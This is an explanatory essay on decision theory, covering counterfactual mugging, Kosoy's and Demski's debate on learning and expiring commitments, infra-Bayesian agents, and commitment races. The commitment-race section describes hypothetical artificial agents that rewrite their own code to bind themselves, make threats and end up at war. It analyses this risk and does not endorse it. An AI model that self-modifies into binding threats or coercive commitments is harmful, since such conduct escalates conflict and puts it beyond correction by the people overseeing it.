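- An agent learns a predictor's rule only from its record of past rounds, meaning what it observed, what it did and what it received.
- Whether Omega pays on heads depends on what the agent would have done on tails.
- Each round has one toss, so no round contains both the agent's answer to the request and Omega's decision about the prize.
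- An agent can learn that one thing depends on another only if some rounds contain both.

If all four are true, the agent cannot learn Omega's rule. Kosoy's version of the argument is about the incomplete models her agent used in XOR blackmail. These models describe only what the agent observes and does. Omega's rule depends on what the agent would have done on a different toss, which is neither an observation nor an action, so none of the models can express the rule.

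The premises about Omega and the toss just describe the game, but the claims about how agents learn are open to question. The answer depends on how often the agent meets Omega.

### A single meeting

The agent can't identify Omega's rule from any outcome of a single round. Suppose the coin lands tails and the agent pays. Its record now contains a request and a loss of $100, as it would if Omega were a cheat who never gives anyone a prize, or a philanthropist who gives $10,000 to everyone on heads. If the coin lands heads and the agent gets $10,000, it can rule out the cheat but not the philanthropist.

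The agent in Nesov's story knows the rule anyway, because Omega explains it and the agent knows Omega is honest. It could have learned this by checking a thousand of Omega's other statements. This gets around the argument, but those checks are weak evidence if Omega might want the $100, because a swindler would tell the truth wherever someone could check and lie only about the prize on heads.

The agent could also watch other people meet Omega. Each person sees only one result of the coin flip, but suppose the agent knows that some belong to a club whose members always pay. If Omega gives prizes on heads to the members and to hardly anyone else, the agent has evidence that prizes go to payers, even though it has never seen the same person both pay and receive a prize.

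### Many meetings with fresh coins

An agent that meets Omega repeatedly can make the same comparison within its own record, provided that Omega tosses a fresh coin each time. Suppose it pays whenever asked during the first 1,000 rounds and refuses during the next 1,000. In the first block, about 500 heads bring in $5,000,000 and about 500 tails cost $50,000, for a net gain of about $4,950 a round. In the second block, it neither pays nor receives anything. The agent can therefore learn that it wins prizes during periods when it pays if asked, even though no single round contains both a payment and a prize. So the last premise of the argument is false for an agent that compares long stretches of its own behaviour.

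Most simple learners don't do this. When Omega asks for money, a value-based learner finds that paying brings −$100 and refusing brings $0, so it comes to refuse. Let x be the probability that the agent pays when asked, and suppose that on heads Omega gives the prize with probability x. The agent averages

0.5 × $10,000x − 0.5 × $100x = $4,950x

a round. It does best at x = 1, but at every value of x refusing looks $100 better at the moment of choice. In Newcomb's problem, a learner of this kind went wrong when Omega could forecast only its odds, and did well when the forecast always matched its action. In counterfactual mugging a perfect forecast doesn't help, because the prize still never arrives in the round in which the learner pays.

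To find the connection between its policy and its prizes, the agent has to change its policy for a while and record the results of each policy separately. Checking whether prizes tend to follow payments would not reveal it. Suppose x stays at 0.9. On heads, the agent then gets the prize nine times in ten, whether it paid or refused the last time Omega asked, because Omega responds to what the agent would do this time, and the agent's earlier random choices don't affect that. Prizes become rarer only when x falls.

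An agent could also pay because of a false model. Suppose it believes that Omega gives the prize on heads if and only if the agent paid at the most recent request. This model refers only to past events, so Kosoy's original agent could hold it. Under this model, a payment costs $100 and secures a prize on every heads before the next tails. With a fair coin, that is one heads on average, so each payment gains the agent $9,900 on average. Omega asks in half the rounds, so the average gain is $4,950 a round, exactly what an agent that always pays earns.

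As long as the agent always pays, nothing in its record contradicts the model. But if it refuses once as an experiment and goes back to paying, the next heads still brings a prize, because Omega correctly forecasts that it would have paid in that round. The agent has learned that it can refuse without losing a prize. If it concludes that this is true in general and starts refusing habitually, the prizes stop. Repeated meetings therefore provide some evidence of Omega's rule, but an agent that tests the rule one action at a time will misinterpret it.

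The trace also depends on there being a new coin toss at each meeting. If a single toss governs every meeting and comes up tails, the agent will never see a prize, whatever it does.

### Committing in order to test the rule

Kosoy's remedy is to let the agent precommit. Before each toss, the agent can bind itself to pay if the coin lands tails, and Omega can see whether it has done so. The commitment lasts only for that round, which limits the damage from a bad one. The agent now chooses whether to commit in every round, however the coin lands, so its record directly shows which choice was followed by the prize. Kosoy says that this makes the assumption about Omega "empirically verifiable", and that reinforcement learning with incomplete models can then solve the problem.

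If the agent commits, it averages $4,950 a round. If it doesn't, it refuses to pay on tails, as a simple learner would, and Omega gives it nothing on heads, so it averages $0. A learner needs only to track these two averages and choose the option with the higher one.

The learner also needs to keep trying commitment for a few rounds. Half the time, the first committed round ends in tails and costs $100. A learner that never experimented after that loss would never commit again. One heads is enough to correct the impression that committing loses money, because a single prize outweighs up to 99 payments. The chance that the first seven committed rounds all land tails is 1 in 128.

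If an agent credits each incomplete model only with what it guarantees, the model must also include the coin's odds. "If I commit, Omega will pay me on heads" guarantees nothing by itself, because in the worst case every toss lands tails and the agent loses $100 a round. If the agent adds that half the tosses land heads, which it can also check, the model guarantees an average of $4,950 a round.

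The test shows how Omega treats agents that commit, but not how it treats an agent that never had the chance to commit. Omega can be compared with a registrar, a less capable being that makes no forecasts and gives the prize on heads only to those who have signed a commitment.

| What the agent does | Average with Omega | Average with the registrar |
|---|---|---|
| Commits before each toss | $4,950 | $4,950 |
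| Never commits, and refuses on tails | $0 | $0 |
| Never commits, but always pays on tails | $4,950 | −$50 |

The simple learner produces only the first two kinds of round, in which the two beings behave identically. To tell them apart, it would have to pay without a commitment for a number of rounds, and its two averages give it no reason to try. The agent in Nesov's story hears of the game only after the toss, so it has to decide whether to pay without having committed, a case the learner never tests. Evidence from committed rounds is relevant to that decision only if the agent has some further reason to think that the being makes forecasts.

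### Keeping the value of what did not happen

An agent that relies on commitments also needs a way to make them. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy called precommitment an "external crutch" for causal and evidential decision theory, whose agents would choose to commit to paying if they could but have no mechanism of their own for doing so. One aim of infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alex Appel, is an agent that pays without precommitting.

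The theory can express the rule that her earlier models could not. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* does this by including Omega's forecast in the state of the world. The agent never observes the forecast, and its hypothesis assigns no probabilities to it but does include the rule that the forecast is correct. If the agent does something that Omega did not forecast, the contradiction rules out that branch. The agent assigns zero loss to that branch because it could never happen.

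The post measures outcomes as losses between 0 and 1. Winning $10,000 is a loss of 0, paying $100 is a loss of 1, and breaking even is a loss of about 0.990. The agent judges each policy by its expected loss under whichever forecast makes that loss larger. Here is the calculation for the version where Omega asks on tails.

| Policy | Loss if Omega forecast "pays" | Loss if Omega forecast "refuses" | Larger loss |
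|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Tails 0.5 × 1, heads 0.5 × 0: total 0.5 | Tails drops out, heads 0.5 × 0.990: total 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | Tails drops out, heads 0.5 × 0: total 0 | Tails 0.5 × 0.990, heads 0.5 × 0.990: total 0.990 | 0.990 |

Paying has the smaller worst-case loss, so the agent pays. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to an average of $4,950 and a loss of 0.990 to $0, the same values as in the usual calculation.

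So far the agent has chosen its policy before the toss. Kosoy explained on AXRP that one can always use the theory this way, choosing the whole policy in advance and then following it. She and Appel wanted an agent that could update on evidence as it arrived and remain dynamically consistent, meaning that it never later wants to depart from the plan it earlier judged best. The obvious update method, conditioning each possibility on what has happened, does not achieve this. Once the agent sees tails and discards heads, the worst case is a loss of 1 for paying and 0.990 for refusing, so the agent refuses, abandoning its plan to pay.

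Aryal and colleagues describe the update rule that avoids this. Each possibility consists of a probability distribution μ with a weight λ, and an offset b, which is a fixed amount added to its value. The value of a return f, the payoff assigned to each complete history, is

λ E_μ[f] + b.

When the agent observes something, it restricts μ to the histories that are still possible. It takes the expected payoff of the histories it has just ruled out and adds that to b. An ordinary Bayesian would discard this amount. (A final step rescales everything, which doesn't change which action is best.)

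The same method works for losses. When the coin lands tails, the possibility that Omega forecast "pays" carries over 0 from heads, and the possibility that it forecast "refuses" carries over 0.495. If the agent pays, the totals are 0.5 + 0 and 0 + 0.495, so its worst case is 0.5. If it refuses, they are 0 + 0 and 0.495 + 0.495, so its worst case is 0.990. These totals are the same as before the toss, so the agent still pays. It has seen the coin land, but the $10,000 it might have won still affects its choice. In this respect the agent is updateless. The hypothesis builds in the middle vantage point, where the agent knows the rule but not the result of the toss.

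### Pseudocausality

The theory doesn't handle every predictor. *Formalizing Newcombian problems* gives a condition, called pseudocausality, under which the theory succeeds. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π\* such that an agent following any suboptimal policy has a positive probability of reaching a situation where it acts differently from π\*.

Counterfactual mugging meets the condition. The optimal policy is to pay when asked. An agent that would refuse is asked in half its rounds and refuses.

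The transparent version of Newcomb's problem does not meet the condition. In this version, Omega fills the large box only if the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the large box full. An agent that would take both boxes in that case never sees a full box, because Omega foresees the choice and always leaves the large box empty. The agent therefore never makes the choice that costs it the million. It behaves the same way as an agent that would have taken only the large box if it were full, but happens to find it empty.

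In this problem an infra-Bayesian agent has no reason to prefer the better policy. That policy, which would in fact earn $1,000,000, is to take only the large box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty. In the worst case, Omega has forecast an agent that always takes both boxes, so the large box is empty. The agent then takes both boxes as forecast, so no contradiction rules this case out, and the policy guarantees only $1,000. Always taking both boxes earns $1,000 and guarantees the same amount, so the agent is indifferent between the two policies.

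Reversing the dependence makes the problem pseudocausal again. Suppose Omega leaves the large box empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is to take only the large box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. An agent with this policy always finds the large box full and leaves with $1,001,000. Its plan for an empty box matters even though it never sees one. The problem is still pseudocausal because an agent that planned to take both boxes in that case would see an empty box, which is all that pseudocausality requires.

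| Problem | The costly mistake | Does an agent disposed to make it ever get to make it? | What the theory recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | Refusing on tails | Yes, in half the rounds | Pay |
| Transparent boxes, Omega reacts to the plan for an empty box | Taking both when the large box is empty | Yes, in every round | Take one if empty, both if full |
| Transparent boxes, Omega reacts to the plan for a full box | Taking both when the large box is full | No | Indifferent about a full box |
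| The same, but Omega sometimes fills the box by mistake | Taking both when the large box is full | Yes, occasionally | Take one if full, given enough rounds |

The last row shows that even a small chance of error by Omega eventually removes the failure. Let ε be the probability that Omega fills the box for an agent that would take both. Such an agent now sometimes sees a full box. If it takes one box whenever it sees a full one, it contradicts the unfavourable forecast each time, so the weight of the possibility that Omega keeps forecasting "takes both" is multiplied by 1 − ε in each round. With ε = 0.01, this weight falls to about 0.37 after 100 rounds and to about 0.00004 after 1,000. Eventually the agent can ignore the possibility, and taking one box becomes the better policy, although this takes more rounds when mistakes are rarer. The exception is less serious in practice because an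 agent facing a real predictor would rarely be certain that mistakes are impossible.

The post's main theorem covers repeated problems of this kind, in the limit where the agent hardly discounts later rounds. If the problem is pseudocausal, the best result the agent can guarantee under its hypothesis approaches the best result available in the actual problem, and any policies that become optimal under the hypothesis also become optimal in the actual problem. In repeated counterfactual mugging with fresh coins, the optimal policy is to pay, which averages $4,950 a round. As with the boxes, repetition helps. If a payer worries that Omega forecasts "refuses" every time, each round eliminates half of that possibility, leaving less than a thousandth after ten rounds.

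This result answers only part of the argument that the rule is unlearnable. Kosoy objected in 2019 that no model available to her agent could express Omega's rule, and the larger class of hypotheses can express it. But the theorem assumes the agent already has the right hypothesis and doesn't describe how the agent would find it. An agent that starts with many hypotheses can rely on the long-run trace described above if it meets Omega often. If it meets Omega only once, it can't rely on that trace, so whether it pays depends on how likely it considered this kind of predictor to begin with.

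*Formalizing Newcombian problems* presents the infra-Bayesian theory as an approximation to Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, which recommends the best policy in all these examples, including the one where infra-Bayesian agents are indifferent. According to the paper, the infra-Bayesian version has the advantage that one can run it as code in an agent that learns from its environment. Aryal and colleagues have begun to do so, but their program handles "stateless" problems, such as Newcomb's problem, in which the agent doesn't move through a sequence of situations. One could make counterfactual mugging stateless by having the agent choose a policy before the coin toss, but the experiment would then leave out the moment when the agent knows that the coin landed tails and has to pay.

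### Whether it is a fair test

Kosoy doubted in 2019 that refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging would count against a capable agent. She thought any sophisticated agent should be able to solve "fair" problems, but said in a comment on Finnveden's post that she wasn't convinced this was one of them. For the same reason, she didn't claim that every sophisticated agent must be able to precommit. She suggested that an agent might want to create a descendant that can make commitments if it suspects that its environment contains predictors like the one in this problem.

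Her doubt fits her view of learning: if an agent could not have found out that prizes go to payers, its refusal shows ignorance, not a flaw in how it decides. By that standard, repeated mugging with fresh coins looks like a fair test, because an agent that refuses forever gives up $4,950 a round and could have discovered this by paying for a while. A single mugging that the agent first hears about after the toss is a fair test only if the agent had some other way to learn the rule, such as good grounds for trusting what Omega says.

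By 2021 Kosoy was giving counterfactual mugging more weight. She said on AXRP that one wants to succeed in all possible setups where something predicts the agent and interacts with it, and she criticized both causal and evidential decision theory for failing at counterfactual mugging. This is compatible with her earlier statement, since solving a problem can be a merit in a theory even if not every good agent has to solve it. But the failure is a weaker objection to the two theories if the problem isn't fair.

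Demski sympathized with the doubt but did not want to give up updateless principles. He agreed that it was reasonable to exclude problems like this one from the fair class for now, because he saw no satisfactory general way to make commitments. He expected existing commitment devices to produce only a patchwork of updateless behaviour, but still had a little hope for something more elegant.

He persisted mainly because the case for updatelessness about empirical facts seemed strong to him wherever the agent's prior is meaningful. He had in mind "realizable" situations, in which the truth is among the hypotheses the agent started with. A coin toss is the simplest example, because an agent that knows the odds and Omega's rule needs no theory of commitment to see that agents that pay do better on average.

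The case for updatelessness is less clear when the agent is uncertain about logic or mathematics. Suppose Omega replaces the coin flip with whether some distant digit of π is even. Before working out the digit, the agent may give each answer a probability of one half, but one of the answers was impossible all along, and those probabilities reflect only how little the agent had calculated. Demski granted that updatelessness works less well here but thought this was no reason to abandon it altogether.

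Demski preferred to settle first on a sensible measure of regret, and then judge any scheme for making commitments by whether it helps an agent keep its regret low. One could instead define good performance by how much an agent loses compared with the commitments it might have made, but he suspected that this gets the order wrong.

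## Committing before the rule is known

Kosoy's agent commits before each toss so that it can learn how Omega treats agents that commit. It therefore has to make its first commitments before it knows this. In the discussion under Finnveden's post, Demski objected that such an agent will make some stupid commitments before it has learned enough to make reasonable ones, and may "screw itself up forever". He asked whether any general version of precommitment would still ensure that the agent learns to behave well.

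### A mugger of unknown type

Suppose there are two types of Omega. Both toss a fair coin and ask for $100 on tails. On heads, the generous type, which is the usual mugger, gives $10,000 to any agent that would have paid on tails, while the hostile type fines such an agent $10,000. Neither type does anything on heads to an agent that would have refused. The agent assigns probability q to facing the generous type.

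A commitment to pay is worth $4,950 against the generous type, as before. Against the hostile type it is worth

0.5 × (−$10,000) − 0.5 × $100 = −$5,050.

An agent that commits to pay without knowing the type can therefore expect, in dollars,

4,950q − 5,050(1 − q) = 10,000q − 5,050.

This is positive only if q is above 0.505. At q = 0.6, committing is worth $950. The agent has a 40 per cent chance of having bound itself to a deal that loses $5,050 on average, and it can't withdraw when it finds out.

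Now suppose that Omega announces its type before it tosses the coin. An agent that waits for the announcement can commit to pay the generous type and refuse the hostile one. At q = 0.6, waiting is worth 0.6 × $4,950 = $2,970, or $2,020 more than committing blind. For any q, the advantage of waiting is $5,050 × (1 − q), the loss avoided multiplied by the chance of meeting the hostile type, so waiting is better even for an agent that is almost sure Omega is generous.

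That holds only if Omega counts commitments made after the announcement. If both types count only earlier commitments, an agent that waits can no longer earn the prize by promising to pay, so it refuses and gets $0. The agent that committed before the announcement still averages $950.

Committing and learning thus conflict only when the predictor rewards agents for committing before they know the rule. Nesov's Omega predicts how the agent will answer a request that comes with a full explanation of the rule, so an agent that knows the rule is as likely to win the prize as one that committed years earlier. Against such a predictor, Demski's objection is a good reason to learn first.

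### Conditional commitments

Even when Omega counts only commitments made before the announcement, the agent can commit to pay if Omega turns out to be generous and to refuse if Omega turns out to be hostile. If Omega counts conditional commitments like this, the agent gets the full $2,970.

| Commitments that Omega counts | Agent's best choice at q = 0.6 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Any made before the toss | Wait for the announcement, then commit if Omega is generous | $2,970 |
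| Those made before the announcement, with or without conditions | Commit now to pay only the generous type | $2,970 |
| Those made before the announcement, without conditions | Commit now to pay | $950 |

A conditional commitment of this kind is a small policy, and an updateless agent that has considered both types would follow it without explicitly committing to it. The agent's ignorance lowers its payoff only with the predictor in the last row.

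The agent's information about Omega's type doesn't have to be very reliable. Suppose the agent gets only a hint, and the hint is right with probability a and doesn't depend on how the coin lands. At q = 0.6, paying only when the hint is favourable is worth 4,990a − 2,020 dollars, or $2,471 when a = 0.9. This conditional commitment beats the blind one as long as the hint is right more than about 60 per cent of the time.

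However, a condition only helps if the agent thinks of it. An agent that has never imagined a hostile Omega will commit to paying Omega unconditionally. A young agent is likely to have many such gaps, and Demski's worry was about agents that know little. The agent therefore also needs some protection against possibilities it hasn't thought of.

### Commitments that expire

Kosoy replied to Demski that commitments have to expire after some finite time. The agent is then free to decide again and can correct mistakes it could not have foreseen.

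Suppose the agent meets the same Omega for ten rounds at q = 0.6. Omega keeps the same type throughout and reveals it at the end of the first round. In that round, it counts only unconditional commitments. The agent can commit permanently, commit for one round and then decide again, or stay out of the first round.

| First commitment | Total if Omega is generous | Total if Omega is hostile | Average |
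|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | $49,500 | −$50,500 | $9,500 |
| One round | $49,500 | −$5,050 | $27,680 |
| None | $44,550 | $0 | $26,730 |

The permanent and one-round commitments earn the same if Omega is generous, because the agent with the one-round commitment renews it each time. If Omega is hostile, the one-round commitment does better by more than $45,000, because that agent stops after one bad round while the permanently committed agent has nine more. Committing for one round is also better than waiting in this example, because a blind commitment is worth $950 in the first round and does no harm afterwards.

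An agent that doesn't know how long learning will take can keep renewing a one-round commitment. If Omega revealed its type only after the fifth round, an agent that renewed until then would average 5 × $950 + 5 × $2,970 = $19,600. A five-round commitment would average the same amount, but the agent would have to guess in advance that learning would take five rounds.

Expiry also suits the far-sighted learners that interest Kosoy. If the agent has thousands of rounds ahead of it, a bad commitment that lasts ten rounds hardly affects its average, whereas one that never expires lowers the average permanently.

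An agent that commits to only one round at a time gives up whatever a predictor would have paid for a longer commitment. Suppose Omega counts only commitments that the agent makes before the first round to cover all ten. The permanent commitment still averages $9,500, but the agent that makes one-round commitments now gets no prizes. In the earlier version, each additional round of blind commitment cost the agent $2,020 on average, so a predictor that wants long commitments would have to pay more than that extra per round to make them worthwhile.

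A commitment must also last until the agent has to act on it. If Omega tosses the coin today and will ask for the money in two years, a one-year commitment is useless, because the agent will be free to refuse by then and Omega can foresee the refusal. Short commitments also work poorly when one toss governs many later meetings, for the same reason.

### Choosing the expiry date later

Any particular time limit looks arbitrary, so Kosoy suggested that the agent might choose a finite cutoff as it goes along. Demski then listed some ways to do this. The agent could set a time limit when it commits, set a time at which it will choose the limit, having learned more by then, or count down through the ordinals.

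Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and after all of those comes ω·2. A sequence of ordinals that keeps getting smaller always ends after finitely many steps, even if it starts at an infinite ordinal. From ω, for example, the agent has to step down to a finite number, and from there it can take only finitely many more steps down.

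In Demski's scheme, the agent attaches an ordinal to its commitment and has to name a smaller one at every time step. The commitment ends when there is no smaller ordinal left to name. An agent that starts at 5 has at most five steps. An agent that starts at ω can name any finite number at the next step, so it chooses the length of the commitment one step after making it. Starting at ω·2 lets it postpone the choice further. For example, it can next name ω + 7, which gives it up to seven more steps before it reaches ω and soon has to name a finite number. The commitment is certain to end in every case, although nobody can say at the start when it will.

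In the ten-round example, the agent could start at ω. Once it learned Omega's type, it would name a number large enough to cover the remaining rounds if Omega was generous, and 0 if Omega was hostile. It would average $27,680, the same as with renewable one-round commitments.

As Demski describes the countdown, the agent can name 0 at the next step, so the commitment has no minimum length. A predictor that rewards only long commitments would therefore have no reason to reward this one. Each step must also be long enough to include both the toss and the payment. Otherwise the agent could see tails, name 0 and keep its $100.

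Demski saw a different difficulty. He suspected that choosing a commitment scheme is like choosing how long to think before fixing a policy. An agent that fixes its policies very early seems more thoroughly updateless but takes longer to perform well, so no setting is best in both respects. He would not mind if a theory of rationality left the agent to pick an ordinal, so long as a larger one was always at least as good, but he wanted an account of rationality that would clarify this trade-off.

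### Losses that outlast the commitment

Kosoy added that an agent whose commitments expire can still ruin itself forever if its environment contains traps, which are situations it can't recover from. She called this a separate problem. Suppose the hostile Omega takes everything the agent owns instead of $10,000, and the agent needs money to play any later game. Its one-round commitment still expires, but the agent has no money left to play again.

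Traps are a separate problem because agents that never commit to anything also face them. Imagine two doors that look the same, one of which locks for good behind anyone who goes through it. An agent that has to go through one of them can find out which is safe only by taking the risk. Whatever method it uses to choose, there is a version of the problem in which it is likely to get locked in. Mathematical guarantees for learning agents therefore usually assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes or knows something about the traps in advance. Expiry limits how long a mistaken commitment lasts, but it doesn't make either assumption true, so an agent worried about traps must also ask how much damage the commitment could do before it expires.

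### Commitment races

Demski agreed that expiring commitments generally lead agents to do the right thing, except in games where agents could do well by recognising that they reason alike. He said the trouble in those games comes from commitment races. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how these races arise among agents that choose actions entirely for their expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care how its present options came about, even if someone created them by threatening it. It gives in to a credible threat whenever it expects a better outcome from giving in than from resisting, and it makes threats whenever it expects the other side to give in.

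The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver swerves to avoid a crash.

To see how strong the temptation is, suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a crash −10. If neither driver throws out the wheel, both swerve and get 0. Let p be the probability that the other driver throws out the wheel without looking first. Throwing out your own wheel without looking is worth (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p. Looking first, and swerving if necessary, is worth −p. Not looking is therefore better when p is below 0.1. If each driver puts p at 0.05, each expects 0.45 from throwing out the wheel without looking and −0.05 from looking first, so both throw out their wheels and crash.

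Other agents can therefore create the incentive that seemed contrived in the case of Omega. A driver gains from committing only before learning what the other driver has done, because a driver who learns that the other has already committed does best to swerve. Letting commitments expire offers little protection, since a commitment has to last only until the cars meet.

*The Commitment Races problem* explains that the race depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, which isn't necessarily the order in which they act. An agent may learn of a commitment by predicting it, long before the two agents meet. If it predicts that the other driver will never swerve, and it hasn't yet committed itself, its best response is to swerve. Thinking carefully about an opponent can therefore make an agent lose. All the agents would be better off if everyone learned more before committing,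 but each has a reason to commit a little sooner than the rest.

Updateless agents are particularly exposed to this pressure. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. No real agent has worked out all the consequences of what it knows, so it has to decide how much game theory to think through before becoming updateless. In the thread under Finnveden's post, Nesov wrote that a general agent that tries to out-commit everyone else "loses all knowledge", because it must fix its commitments before taking any of it into account. Kokotajlo writes that he resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and is now glad that he had no way to make the resolution binding.

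Committing to be fair may not prevent a disaster. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial intelligences that each think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but with slightly different definitions of bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Years later they meet, and their commitments force them into war.

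These standards can give very different answers. Say two parties are dividing $100, where the first values every dollar equally and the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each, since no other division has a larger product of gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party two thirds of its maximum gain, so the first receives $66.67 and the second $33.33. If the first party insists on $66.67 and the second on $50, their demands exceed the money available by $16.67, even though each demand is fair under one of these well-regarded solutions.

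### Whether agents could avoid the race

Kokotajlo argues that even sensible agents who see this problem coming may commit badly, because the advantage of being early pushes them to commit sooner than would otherwise be best, when they may be less wise than they will be later. He also argues that threats and costly fights could be more common among artificial agents than among people, where they are fairly rare. People cannot easily bind themselves, but an artificial agent could do so by altering its own code, and he expects reputation to restrain such agents less. He offers these as reasons to take the problem seriously, but he holds his claims weakly and is not certain that the problem is a big one.

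A more direct reply denies that agents are under any time pressure. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that an agent can think for as long as it likes about what to commit to, provided that it commits before simulating the other side. The agent could then use everything it knows about bargaining in general and would have to remain ignorant only of the other side's particular commitment.

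Two agents that commit without looking may still make incompatible demands, so the post proposes punishments that grow with the size of the conflict. Suppose each side commits to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each takes 50 per cent and then destroys whatever the other holds above 49. After that, each side destroys a further half a point of the other's share for every point its own share is below 51. Both shares shrink to 49, 48, 47.5 and so on, and settle at 47 per cent. Each side loses three points from its original 50, whereas a simple threat of war might have destroyed the whole pie.

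The second stage of the punishment deters greedy demands. Without it, a side could demand 70 per cent, hoping the other would ask for only 30. If the other asked for 51 instead, the greedy side would still keep 49 per cent, which is as much as it could have got from a modest demand. When both sides apply the rule with the second stage included, the greedy side gets 28 per cent and the other gets 9.

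The scheme requires the two sides to guess each other's demands fairly well. If both follow the same rule and both demand d per cent, where d is more than 50, each ends up with 200 − 3d per cent of the pie. Each gets 35 per cent if both demand 55, 20 per cent if both demand 60, and nothing if both demand two thirds of the pie. The parties in the $100 example might well be far enough apart to lose a great deal. According to the post, superintelligent agents should guess well because they would understand one another's biases, but it offers no proof.

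Its author soon found a gap in the argument that there is no time pressure. Suppose an agent has turned itself into something like a rock with an ultimatum written on it, so that it makes a single demand and can't respond to anything. The other side could add an exception to its own commitment, saying that it will give in to such an agent if the agent bound itself before it could have known about the exception. This exception helps whenever the two meet, and it seems to do no harm, since it covers only agents that it didn't influence. But if many agents reason this way, those that bind themselves early and in ignorance win, so agents again have a reason to rush to commit. In the revised post, the author concedes that commitment races may remain a serious problem and that an agent might find it hard to avoid accidentally imagining the other side accurately. The author now claims only that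 graded punishment would keep a small overlap from escalating into disaster.

A commenter defended a more stubborn response, using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The commenter argued that outside causal decision theory, a player can refuse an unfair offer even if that means getting nothing, because a disposition to refuse makes such offers less likely. A player can also refuse only some of the time. If the players are dividing $10 and the responder considers $5 fair, it can accept a demand for $6 with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5, so it gains nothing by demanding $6 instead of $5. The responder gives up about $0.67 on average each time someone makes the demand anyway.

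On this view, becoming a rock does not avoid the refusal, because the refusal is aimed at the earlier decision to become one, and whoever made that decision could have anticipated it. If rocks did well for a while, more agents would become rocks, others would come to suspect every rock they met, and the tactic would stop working. The post's author thought this might be more correct than the original argument, but noted that it assumes the responder's disposition to refuse influences agents that may be too simple to simulate the responder. Such agents might still imagine some simple part of the responder's reasoning, such as a rule against accepting unfair offers. An agent that commits before considering even that much will not be deterred, and each refusal it meets will leave both sides worse off.

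## How an updateless agent responds to evidence, and when its prior prevents it

An updateless agent can respond to later evidence, though Kokotajlo's comparison between becoming updateless and making many commitments at once may suggest otherwise. As Dai's urn example showed, the agent's policy can prescribe different actions for different observations. But the agent can't revise the probabilities it used to judge the policy. In some situations this limit makes no difference, and in others it stops the evidence from affecting the agent's choice at all.

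### Two envelopes

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that updateless agents can easily fail to learn. The LessWrong commenter cousin_it replied with an example in which such an agent learns without trouble. One of two identical-looking envelopes holds $100, and opening the other costs the agent $10,000. A long computation would reveal which is which. Suppose the agent's prior gives each arrangement a probability of one half.

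| Policy | If the left envelope holds $100 | If the right envelope holds $100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left, whatever the computation shows | $100 | −$10,000 | −$4,950 |
| Open the right, whatever the computation shows | −$10,000 | $100 | −$4,950 |
| Open neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Compute, then open the envelope with the money | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The best policy is to run the computation and act on the result. An agent that has no time to run the computation leaves both envelopes closed, because opening one blindly loses $4,950 on average.

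The updateless agent also gives unreliable evidence its proper weight. Suppose it has time only for a shortcut that gives the right answer with probability a. Following the shortcut is worth

100a − 10,000(1 − a) = 10,100a − 10,000

dollars, which is positive only if a is above about 0.99. A Bayesian who updated on the shortcut's answer would believe it with probability a, do the same sum and open the envelope under the same condition.

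This agreement holds for a whole class of problems. Suppose that each possible world w shows the agent one observation, and that the payoff u in that world depends only on what the agent does after seeing it. Suppose also that the agent's policy affects neither the probabilities of the worlds nor what it observes in them. If we group the worlds by observation, the value of a policy π is

Σ P(o) × [Σ P(w | o) u(w, π(o))],

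where the outer sum runs over observations o and the inner sum over the worlds in which the agent sees o. The part in brackets is exactly what an updateful agent calculates after seeing o. Each action π(o) appears in only one bracket, so the agent can choose it without considering the others, and the factor P(o) has no effect on which action is best. The updateless policy therefore prescribes the same actions as updating would.

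Dai explains in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that his procedure gets this result without setting the probability of an excluded world to zero and rescaling the rest. When the agent receives an observation, it can ignore every world that its response to that observation doesn't affect. Those worlds keep their probabilities, but they contribute the same amount whichever action the agent picks.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent can't ignore the heads world after seeing tails, because its payoff in the heads world depends on what it does after tails. Updateless decision theory exists to handle such connections between worlds, but a prior may also contain unintended ones.

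### Lizard World

According to Demski, the claim that UDT pays the counterfactual mugger depends on an assumption that people rarely state. Even if a real agent has strong evidence that it faces Omega, it will pay only if nothing else in its prior gives it a stronger reason to refuse.

Demski illustrates this with Lizard World, a place the agent might have ended up in instead of Earth. The lizards there value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They richly reward any agent whose policy, including its policy for life on Earth, agrees with updateful decision theory. (An agent that refuses Omega in order to earn this reward is itself acting updatelessly, since it gives up something on Earth for a gain elsewhere. The lizards overlook that one exception.)

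Let w be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the reward in dollars. Suppose that the agent would meet Omega once if it lived on Earth, and never in Lizard World. A policy of paying Omega then gains $4,950 on average on Earth and forfeits R in Lizard World, so the updateless agent refuses if

wR > (1 − w) × 4,950.

Demski sets w at one half, which makes any reward above $4,950 large enough. For less credible lizards the reward has to be larger.

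| Prior probability of Lizard World | Reward above which the agent refuses Omega on Earth |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4,950 |
| 0.1 | $44,550 |
| 0.01 | $490,050 |
| 0.001 | $4,945,050 |
| 0.000001 | about $4.95 billion |

The agent can't avoid this problem by making its policy conditional, as it did with the envelopes. It would like to pay Omega on Earth and behave updatefully in Lizard World, and it could easily tell the two places apart. But the lizards base their reward on what it would do on Earth, so a policy of paying on Earth loses the reward however the agent behaves in Lizard World.

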